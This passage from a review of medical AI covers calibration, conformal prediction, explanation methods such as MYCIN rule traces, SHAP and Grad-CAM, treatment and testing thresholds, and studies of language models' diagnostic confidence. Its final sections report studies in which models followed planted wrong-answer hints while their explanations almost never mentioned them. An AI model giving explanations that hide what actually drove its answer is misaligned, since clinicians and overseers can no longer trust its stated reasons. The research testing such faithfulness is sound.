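The classifier's percentages don't have to be calibrated for this to hold.

The guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. If the lists include the true disease for 846 patients in the first group and 54 in the second, the overall rate is 90%, but the lists omit the true disease for almost half the patients with the rare one. A doctor can't read the guarantee as a 90% chance that a particular patient's disease is on the list, since the rate may be much lower for patients like that one.

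A weak classifier can meet the guarantee only with long lists. If the 90th percentage in step 2 had been 2%, the list would have to include every disease to which the classifier gave at least 2%, which could be as many as 50. A list that long would be of little use to a doctor except to show that the classifier can't narrow down the diagnosis. Lowering the target to 80% would shorten the lists but allow twice as many misses.

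### Why calibration fails at another hospital

Both repairs assume that new patients resemble the held-out cases. Suppose a developer trains a system at a hospital where 20% of patients have a certain disease, and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability to 60%. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the same finding raises it to 24%. Like the Centor score, the system has its original pre-test probability built in, so it will still give 60% at the clinic.

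If nothing else differs between the two places, the clinic can correct the figure by multiplying the system's odds by the ratio of the pre-test odds:

$$1.5 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.32$$

Odds of 0.32 correspond to a probability of 24%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so a system can remain just as good at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it at the clinic, even though its probabilities are much too high.

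The clinic usually differs in more than the pre-test probability. It may have a different kind of scanner, or its doctors may order a test only for patients who already look ill, which changes how informative the result is. Differences like these may explain why de Dombal's program did worse outside Leeds. In such cases a hospital has to collect its own patients' results and recalibrate the system. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, because its 90% rate applies only to the population the held-out cases came from.

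It isn't clear what a clinic should correct in a language model's confidence figure. The model's training text comes from textbooks, case reports and websites, so there is no single hospital's pre-test probability for the clinic to replace with its own.

### Whether confidence follows the evidence

A system's confidence should fall when findings are weak, missing or contradictory. To test whether it does, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 cases of memory trouble caused by either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression for *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. The cases varied in how strongly the findings favoured one cause, and some left out information or included signs of both. In the main test, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, received each case in three formats.

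The model was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was 78%, so it was underconfident overall. It was more confident when it was right (AUROC 0.88), though that figure is based on only seven wrong answers. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information made no significant difference.

Five of the seven errors came from cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's and some signs of depression. The model was right in only four of the nine trials on these cases, but its average confidence was 73%. The nine trials came from just three cases, so the exact figures are unreliable, but good average results can hide poor results on one type of case. Temperature scaling would not fix this, because correcting the model's general underconfidence would raise all its confidence figures, including the 73% that was already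 too high.

Nazzal also tested larger models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5, the newest of the five, made no errors, but its average confidence was 79%. A doctor who took that figure literally would expect about one in five of its answers to be wrong.

#### Confidence during a work-up

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tracked the confidence of 13 models as they collected information on difficult brain and spine cases. The models, which can interpret both text and images, started with a short history and requested scans one at a time. After each request, they gave four possible diagnoses with probabilities that added up to 100%.

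The researchers scored each model by adding up the probability it gave to correct or acceptable diagnoses and subtracting the probability it gave to the rest. A score of *S* means that correct or acceptable diagnoses received (1 + *S*)/2 of the total probability. At the end of the work-up, this share was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average for all 13 models was 47%, and the lowest was 18%, for MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model.

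These shares reflect knowledge as well as confidence, so they don't measure calibration. A model that gives 25% to each of four diseases, one of which is right, scores badly even if 25% is a well-calibrated estimate. Some of the misplaced confidence came from misreading the scans. A selection of models gave noticeably more probability to acceptable diagnoses when they also received experts' written descriptions of the images.

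A model could also reach the right answer with an incomplete work-up. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this measure, reached an adequate diagnosis with all the essential scans in only 31% of cases. A doctor could not tell from a confidence figure alone whether the model had skipped an important scan.

In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) measured confidence before and after a model ordered tests. Six models questioned and examined a simulated patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered laboratory tests and scans, and then gave a final diagnosis.

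| Model | Right before tests | Confidence before tests | Right after tests | Confidence after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 45% | 35% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 38% | 32% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 33% | 23% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 49% | 23% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 29% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 30% | 16% | 36% |

Only exact matches count as right here, so the models look more overconfident than they would under more lenient marking. But in five of the six, tests raised confidence more than accuracy. A system like MAI-DxO, which uses its own certainty to decide when to stop, could therefore stop too early. Newer models have since superseded all six.

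#### Checking whether there is enough information

Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of calculating confidence, using GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, which are also now out of date. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information, and checked whether average confidence rose with accuracy.

Asking the model to state its confidence worked best on this test. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. Token-based methods were less dependable. With Llama 3.1, one method had a correlation of 0.98 on exam cases but only 0.51 on simulated conversations. Each correlation is based on only six points and, like the R² in the trial with medical interns, can't show general overconfidence.

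When the researchers looked at individual answers instead of averages, no method was best on every dataset. Stated confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers in the two sets of doctor–patient conversations, while repeated sampling was better on the exam cases.

All 27 methods assess only the answer, but a diagnosis can be correct even though the information so far doesn't justify it. A patient with stomach pain and a fever may well have food poisoning, but could also have appendicitis. Ren and colleagues therefore built MedConf, which checks the evidence. It looks up the diagnosis in medical texts, lists the expected symptoms with their importance, and marks each one as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said. The language model then turns these marks into a confidence figure. In one example, the model diagnosed appendicitis in a patient with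 stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fitted, but decisive symptoms were missing, so the confidence was only 30%. MedConf separated right from wrong answers better than the existing methods on all three sets of cases.

Another way is to train a model to recognise when it has too little information. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, did this with ConfiDx, a group of four open language models trained on about 17,000 hospital notes covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. In half of all the notes they collected, the evidence did not meet the diagnostic criteria. For example, a patient with chest pain and breathlessness may have had a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle, and only a scan of the coronary arteries can show which. ConfiDx's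 task is to flag such a case and explain why it is uncertain.

Before training, the models almost never recognised uncertain cases, and the best scored 0.06 out of 1. After training, they scored between 0.59 and 0.66. They averaged 0.50 on notes from a different institution, the University of Minnesota, and 0.47 on diseases that were not in the training data. Half the notes in each of these sets were uncertain too, so a change in the proportion of uncertain cases can't explain the drop. The Minnesota notes were much shorter, which may be part of the reason.

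On published case reports, ConfiDx scored 0.80 to 0.90, while five much larger models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) scored 0.45 to 0.65. Newer models have since superseded all five.

### Comparing stated confidence with the alternatives

Stated confidence is the easiest figure to get from a language model, but other measures can be more accurate. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to solve 94 multiple-choice cases, 20 times each. They compared the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of the 20 answers that agreed, and a combination of the two.

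The combined figure was the share of answers that chose an option, multiplied by the average confidence stated with those answers. If 12 of 20 answers chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, the combined figure for A was 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
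| AUROC, agreement | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, combined | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| ECE, agreement | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ECE, combined | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement distinguished them much better. For two other models, the differences in AUROC between measures were small enough to be due to chance. The older GPT-4o had an AUROC of about 0.6 on every measure and was the worst calibrated of the four.

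The combined figure had clearly lower calibration errors, perhaps partly because multiplying two percentages gives a result no higher than either, which helps when both are too high. The same calculation would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model, such as GPT-5.5 on Nazzal's cases. Repeated sampling also means waiting and paying for 20 answers instead of one.

Token probability can be calculated from a single answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compares it with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, answered 98% of questions correctly when its token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% when it was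 below. The researchers could not include Claude or Gemini models because these did not provide token probabilities at the time.

These results differ sharply from those of Gao and colleagues, who found token probabilities useless, even though the two studies used closely related models. Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.84 on the exam questions, while Llama 3 70B did no better than chance on patient records. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. An exam question has a settled answer, and a model that hasn't learned it will spread its probability over several options. In Gao and colleagues' study, the models had to estimate a patient's risk from a long list of measurements. Token probability may therefore be a fair guide to whether a model has learned a medical fact, but a poor one to whether a patient has a disease.

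*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025) also reports that stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. Twelve models answered 1,965 multiple-choice questions and divided 100% confidence among the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 5.4 points. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

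Researchers tested GPT-4o in both 2025 studies, and its stated confidence differed greatly between them. When asked for a single rating from 0 to 100, it consistently gave more than 80. When asked to divide 100% among the options, it gave an average confidence of 63%, although it was right 74% of the time. The studies used different questions, but the way researchers asked for the figure probably explains much of the difference. A hospital that tests a model's calibration with one prompt therefore can't assume that the result holds for another.

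Newer models have superseded all the models in the 2025 studies, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. The AUROCs of about 0.7 for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet suggest that stated confidence has become more informative, but Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC of 0.53 shows that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily give a more useful confidence figure.

### Machines and doctors on the same cases

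The 94 ultrasound cases came from a Korean medical society's website, where subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, had already answered them. On the median case, 59% of the subscribers were right. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did better, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worse. The study has no confidence ratings from the subscribers, so it can't show whether they were better than the models at recognizing their own errors.

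The six models that Chiu and colleagues tested were overconfident by 20 to 47 percentage points after ordering tests, and the internists in Meyer's study were overconfident by about 17 to 58. Both groups were often far too sure of wrong diagnoses, but the cases and marking differed too much between the studies to show which group was better calibrated.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of GPT-4 and human clinicians at estimating the probability of disease before and after testing. Gao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that GPT-4 may improve on clinicians' pre-test probabilities for some conditions, although its overall performance was poor. The practitioners in Morgan's survey greatly overestimated pre-test probabilities, so a system can do better than clinicians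 here without being very accurate.

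## How a system gives reasons for a diagnosis, a test or a treatment

A doctor can't tell from a figure like "pneumonia, 80%", even an accurate one, which findings produced it or what to do next. Developers have tried to show which findings led to a figure in several ways, from lists of rules to coloured images. Giving reasons for the next step is harder, because the case for ordering a test or starting a treatment also depends on how much good and harm that test or treatment could do.

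### Rule traces

MYCIN, the Stanford program for serious infections, was one of the first medical programs that could show its reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces the feature to a debugging command, RULE, which programmers could type to see which rule had led MYCIN to ask a question. The team realised that the same rule, translated from code into English, would partly justify the question to a doctor. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

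Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the finished version in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN stored its goals in a tree. Under each goal it recorded the rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree from a question to its purpose, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed what it had already established about the organism, that it was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, which was that if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut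 bacteria. When the doctor typed HOW about the gram stain, the program answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

A doctor could see from this which facts and rules had led to a conclusion, but not why a rule was true. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He encountered it when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A student who knew only the rule could not judge when a dangerous infection might justify breaking it.

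The order of MYCIN's questions could be just as hard to justify. The program tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the missing medical knowledge behind 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. For a rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, it gave the explanation that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. But such explanations have no natural stopping point. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds.

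Doctors had the same difficulty as the program. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative answers. Clancey also found that a reason can be useful without being true. For example, medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, but the sign is still valid.

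### Contributions of individual findings

Many later models have no readable rules to display. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) instead takes the difference between the patient's predicted probability and the average patient's, and divides it among the patient's findings. It is based on a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model gives the average patient with abdominal pain a 10% chance of appendicitis. It gives 30% if the only known finding is tenderness in the lower right abdomen, 20% if the only known finding is a raised white cell count, and 60% if the patient has both. How much each finding adds depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages each finding's contribution over the possible orders.

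| Order | Tenderness adds | White cell count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tenderness first | 20 points | 30 points |
| White cell count first | 40 points | 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The output would be "average patient 10%, tenderness +30, white cell count +20, this patient 60%". In general, for *n* findings, the contribution of finding *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(\text{earlier findings and } i) - v(\text{earlier findings})\bigr]$$

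where *v* is the model's prediction when it knows only the findings in brackets. With 20 findings there are more than two quintillion orders, so software uses shortcuts or a sample. It also has to calculate what the model would predict without a finding, usually by filling in values from other patients and averaging the results.

A doctor can use SHAP to see which findings changed the model's estimate and by how much, but not whether they are good medical evidence. For example, the fact that a blood test was taken at 3 a.m. might add eight points to the estimate because doctors order tests at that hour only for patients who worry them. The timing did not cause the illness, and the model may be reflecting a doctor's hunch.

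Researchers use related methods to find which words in a prompt influence a language model. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, asking it to classify a woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. Influential words included "glucose" and "148", her glucose level. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a missed case and a false alarm were equally bad. The influence of "148" shifted from high risk towards low, although her glucose level is the same evidence about her health however bad each error is.

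### Heatmaps on images

A list of contributions is less useful for an X-ray, because a doctor can't interpret a single pixel on its own. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coloured overlay instead. It works with image classifiers that record, on a coarse grid, how strongly each of hundreds of learned patterns appears in each square of the picture.

1. For each pattern, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger. The average over the grid is the pattern's weight.
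2. In each square, multiply the strength of every pattern by its weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour the highest totals red.

If there were only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a square where their strengths are 3 and 1 would get 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A square with strengths of 0 and 4 would get −0.8, which becomes zero.

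The result might be a chest X-ray labelled "pneumonia, 87%" with a red patch over the lower right lung. The patch shows where the influential patterns were, but not whether they came from cloudy lung tissue, a broken rib or a tube in the chest. The patch is also blurry. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the grid has seven columns, each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, which may be larger than a small tumour.

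### Similar past cases

A system can also support a diagnosis by showing earlier patients who resemble the new one. It turns each case into a list of numbers, often taken from inside a neural network, and calculates the distance between the new list and every list in an archive. It then displays the closest cases with their confirmed diagnoses, for example "seven of the ten most similar moles were melanomas". (Dr. CaBot also retrieves similar cases, but as models of how to argue and not as evidence about the patient.)

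Doctors can look at the old cases and decide whether the comparison is fair, but they can't see why the system treated the cases as similar. It may have matched two photographs because of the shape of the mole or because of the lighting. The share of melanomas will also be too high for general practice if the archive contains only moles that doctors found suspicious enough to remove.

### Written rationales

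A language model can write its reasons in ordinary text, either step by step before the diagnosis or after it. For example, it might write, "Fever, a productive cough and crackles at the base of the right lung suggest pneumonia. A clot is less likely because the breathlessness came on gradually."

This is the most flexible kind of explanation. The text can include the medical reasons missing from MYCIN's rules, and a doctor can ask for more detail. A colleague can check every statement, but can't tell from the text whether these reasons produced the diagnosis. The example contains no numbers, so a doctor can't tell whether "less likely" means 30% or 1%.

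### From a probability to a treatment

Even a perfect explanation of a diagnosis doesn't settle whether to treat. A doctor might give antibiotics to a patient with a 10% chance of meningitis, but not operate on one with a 10% chance of appendicitis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to make such decisions consistently.

Let *p* be the probability of the disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit *B*, compared with not treating. Treating a patient who doesn't have it does a harm *H*, such as side effects. On average, treatment therefore gains

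$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is positive when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *H*/*B*, or equivalently when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If 100 patients with a 20% chance of disease are treated, 20 gain 4 units each and 80 lose 1 unit each, so the total gain and the total loss are both 80. Treatment does more good than harm only when the chance of disease is above 20%.

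The units can be anything that measures both outcomes, such as days of illness, but somebody has to decide how many days of nausea are as bad as a day of pneumonia. Patients may reasonably disagree, so two people with the same probability of disease may need different treatment.

Guidelines can recommend treatment at probabilities far below 50%. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), an American guideline recommends some form of preventive treatment for healthy women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. If that threshold came from the formula, the benefit of treatment to a woman who would have developed cancer would be about 58 times the harm to one who would not. The paper calls it curious that the threshold does not vary with age or other illnesses, since both may change the harm and the benefit.

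### When a test is worth ordering

A test can help the patient only if some result would change what the doctor does. Suppose the treatment threshold is 20%, and a test has a likelihood ratio of 6 for a positive result and 0.2 for a negative one.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.4% | No, whatever the result |
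| 10% | 40% | 2% | Only if positive |
| 70% | 93% | 32% | Yes, whatever the result |

For the patient at 10%, a positive result would put the probability above the threshold and a negative one would put it below, so the test can change the plan. For the other patients, it would change the probability but not the plan. A positive result raises the probability to the threshold only if the patient starts at 4% or more, and a negative one lowers it below the threshold only if the patient starts at less than 56%. A free and harmless test is therefore worth doing when the starting probability is between 4% and 56%.

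Real tests have risks, which narrow the range of disease probabilities in which a doctor should test. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower end of this range the "testing" threshold and the upper end the "test-treatment" threshold. Below the testing threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat without testing.

The likelihood ratios of 6 and 0.2 imply that the test detects 83% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 14% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients with a 10% chance of disease, about 83 would get treatment they need and 124 would get treatment they don't. Compared with treating nobody, the gain is 83 × 4 − 124 × 1 = 208 units, or about 0.2 per patient. The test is worth ordering only if it does less harm than that. If it does 0.1 units of harm per patient, the range of starting probabilities that justify testing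 shrinks to between 7% and 49%.

### What a complete reason for a test would contain

For the patient at 10%, a complete reason might look like this:

- The probability of the disease is 10%. Treatment is worthwhile above 20%, because it does four times as much good to a patient with the disease as harm to one without it. Without the test, the plan is not to treat.
- About 21 in 100 patients like this one test positive. A positive result would raise the probability to 40%, and the plan would change to treatment.
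- The other 79 test negative. A negative result would lower the probability to 2%, and the plan would stay the same.
- The risk, delay and cost of the test are together about as bad as a tenth of an unnecessary treatment. The expected gain is about twice that.

A colleague or patient can dispute any of these figures separately. For example, a patient who dreads the side effects might put the harm of unnecessary treatment at 3 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 3/7, or 43%. A positive result would then no longer justify treatment, so the test would be pointless for this patient, even though the probability estimates are unchanged.

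MYCIN's WHY command showed which rule needed a fact, but not whether the answer could change the treatment. The program's certainty factors also mixed probability with value. Clancey notes that a certainty factor could reflect both how strongly the evidence supported a diagnosis and how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. MAI-DxO has separate roles for choosing informative tests and for limiting their cost, but it weighs these aims through a written debate instead of a calculation.

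ACTMED, a system by Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, comes closer. A language model estimates the probability of one disease. For each available test it then generates several plausible results and estimates the probability again after each one. The system recommends the test whose results would change the probability most on average. It measures the change from *p* to *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes:

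$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For one patient who might have hepatitis C, a test for the liver enzyme AST scored 0.316 and the next best test scored 0.191. After the AST result, no other test scored above 0.028, so more testing would have added little. Doctors can see the simulated results and how they affect the probability. Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of the system's decisions and judged 94.5% of them reasonable.

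However, a test that changes the probability a lot need not change the treatment. ACTMED scores the test in the table above at 0.10 for the patient at 10% and 0.22 for the patient at 70%, but only the first patient's treatment depends on the result. ACTMED can take costs into account and stop when further tests are unlikely to matter. But in their experiments, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave every test the same cost, because realistic costs would have required expert advice. They also used a threshold of 50% for every disease.

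### How well language models justify tests and treatments

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, gave five language models 957 published cases without the test results and asked which tests to order. No model requested more than 44% of the tests that the patients' doctors had done, and no more than 42% of any model's requests matched those tests. An extra test isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctors may have left out something useful. But when an automated checker compared the models' reasons with medical sources, it rated about 95% of the steps correct for most models. A model can therefore give factually correct reasons for a poor choice of tests.

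The researchers could not check whether the models had left out important reasons for a test, because case reports rarely record why the doctors ordered it. This lack of examples may also make it harder for models to learn to give such reasons.

The good scores are partly due to the marking schemes. In *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models questioned simulated patients and ordered tests. Five other models marked the consultations, and their marks agreed well with those of human experts. The average mark for justifying tests ranged from 7.4 to 9.3 out of 10. For full marks, a model had to order the essential tests, match its tests to the possible diagnoses, follow guidelines and state the tests' purpose clearly. It did not have to give probabilities, say what each result would change, or mention the costs and harms. "To rule out pneumonia" could count as a clear purpose even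 if the doctor would prescribe antibiotics whatever the X-ray showed.

The same models scored at most 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty and planning how to resolve it. These scores are probably too harsh, because Tang and colleagues told the models to finish with a single, specific disease.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request information one item at a time in three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. On average they scored 67% for diagnosis, 59% for treatment and 44% for weighing alternative diagnoses. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they often did not request genetic results that affect the choice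 of treatment.

Their written reasoning looked much better. The seventeen models that provided it in full averaged 8.2 out of 10 on an adapted clinical reasoning scale, scoring highest for explaining the leading diagnosis and lower for considering alternatives. Braitsch and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning quality was unrelated to accuracy, but their results show that models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56). One exception was GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 8.9 for reasoning but only 56% overall. Its rationale alone would not have shown a reader which results it had never requested.

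### The threshold behind a recommendation

A system that recommends treatment without mentioning harms and benefits still needs a threshold for recommending it. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) points out that a language model answering yes or no normally picks the more probable word, which amounts to a threshold of 50%, and reports that this is often a poor choice. The threshold applies to the probability of the word "yes", not the probability of disease, so a model might well answer "yes" for a patient whose risk it puts at 15%.

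Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred the threshold from models' answers. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and whether to send the patient to hospital. If a model sends nearly everyone whose risk it puts above 9% and nearly nobody below, it is acting as though a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, since 1/(1 + 10) is about 9%. When the prompt didn't mention the consequences of either error, all the models treated a missed emergency as worse to some degree, but the ratio varied widely between models and even between settings of the same model.

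The study followed up a test in which ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service for consumers, recognised only 48% of emergencies. GPT-5 mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked patients well by urgency, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem. When the researchers told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. These figures are based on 64 emergencies, which appear to be only four cases in 16 versions each. Under a broader definition of an emergency, which covered 640 descriptions, the rise was about 30%.

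Models differ in how well they follow such instructions. GPT-5.4 matched the requested ratios closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and worded the same trade-off in different ways. For example, a 33% threshold for testing is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test. The strongest models made largely consistent decisions across the wordings, but weaker models were much less consistent.

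Liu and colleagues had four older open models classify the diabetes risk of 768 women under 11 different ratios between the costs of a missed case and a false alarm. They worded the costs in three ways, which gave 12 combinations of model and wording. The model responded correctly to both costs in only two of these combinations. Often it reacted to a larger number in the same way, whichever cost the number described.

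Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians, rather than the model, decide how heavily to count false positives relative to false negatives, and that they review a modest number of local cases. The hospital can then find the threshold that gives the best results on those cases and apply it to the model's probabilities. This works even if all the probabilities are too high or too low, as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its probabilities and the outcomes stays stable.

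## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A hospital can check a system's probabilities against patient outcomes, but it has no similar record for checking the system's stated reasons. Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the answer, by changing the case or the system and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change as they should.

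### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose a language model diagnoses pneumonia and gives fever, a cough and crackles in the lung as its reasons. The patient's notes also contain the words "GP suspects pneumonia", which the explanation leaves out. A researcher deletes those words and asks again several times, because a model's answers vary at random. If the model now usually diagnoses heart failure, the GP's suspicion was part of the reason for the first answer, and the explanation was incomplete.

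The researcher can also delete a finding that the explanation does mention. If the model still diagnoses pneumonia without the fever, the fever wasn't necessary. This result is weaker evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the cough and crackles together may have been enough. A doctor could honestly list all three findings and reach the same diagnosis with any two.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran both tests on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In the first test, they added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

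| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Right with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they accepted a hint that simply stated the answer. But for two of the three models, a reader of the explanation would almost never have learned that the hint had decided the answer. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions of the hint with a keyword filter, which may have missed some subtle ones. Newer models have replaced all three.

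For the second test, the models had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, but this is a minimum estimate of the evidence's influence, because each deletion left the other quotations in place. Overall, the deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, as one would expect if some of the evidence mattered. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which is misleading. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

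A third test was more reassuring. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had shown older models a series of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues repeated this test on the medical questions, using option B, and the three newer models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. The newer models may be more robust to such patterns, or the questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

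*MedOmni-45°* (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions, using subtler hints. These included text imitating a clinical guideline or a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, and a reminder of the model's earlier answer. GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in 20 to 30% of its explanations, and QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, did so in up to 84%. On average, the rate fell below 10% for hints hidden in structured data and for reminders of the model's earlier answer. The reminders rarely changed the answer, so there was less to acknowledge.

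#### Ordinary facts about the patient

Few medical notes contain a line giving the correct answer, so these tests may not show how faithful explanations are in ordinary use. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested explanations without hints. They used a language model to remove one fact at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, from 30 exam cases. They gave each version to the models being tested 50 times and measured how much removing the fact changed the answers. They also counted how often the explanations cited that fact. Faithful explanations should most often cite the facts with the largest effects.

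The correlation between effect and citation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be perfect. The figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59). All three models are also now old.

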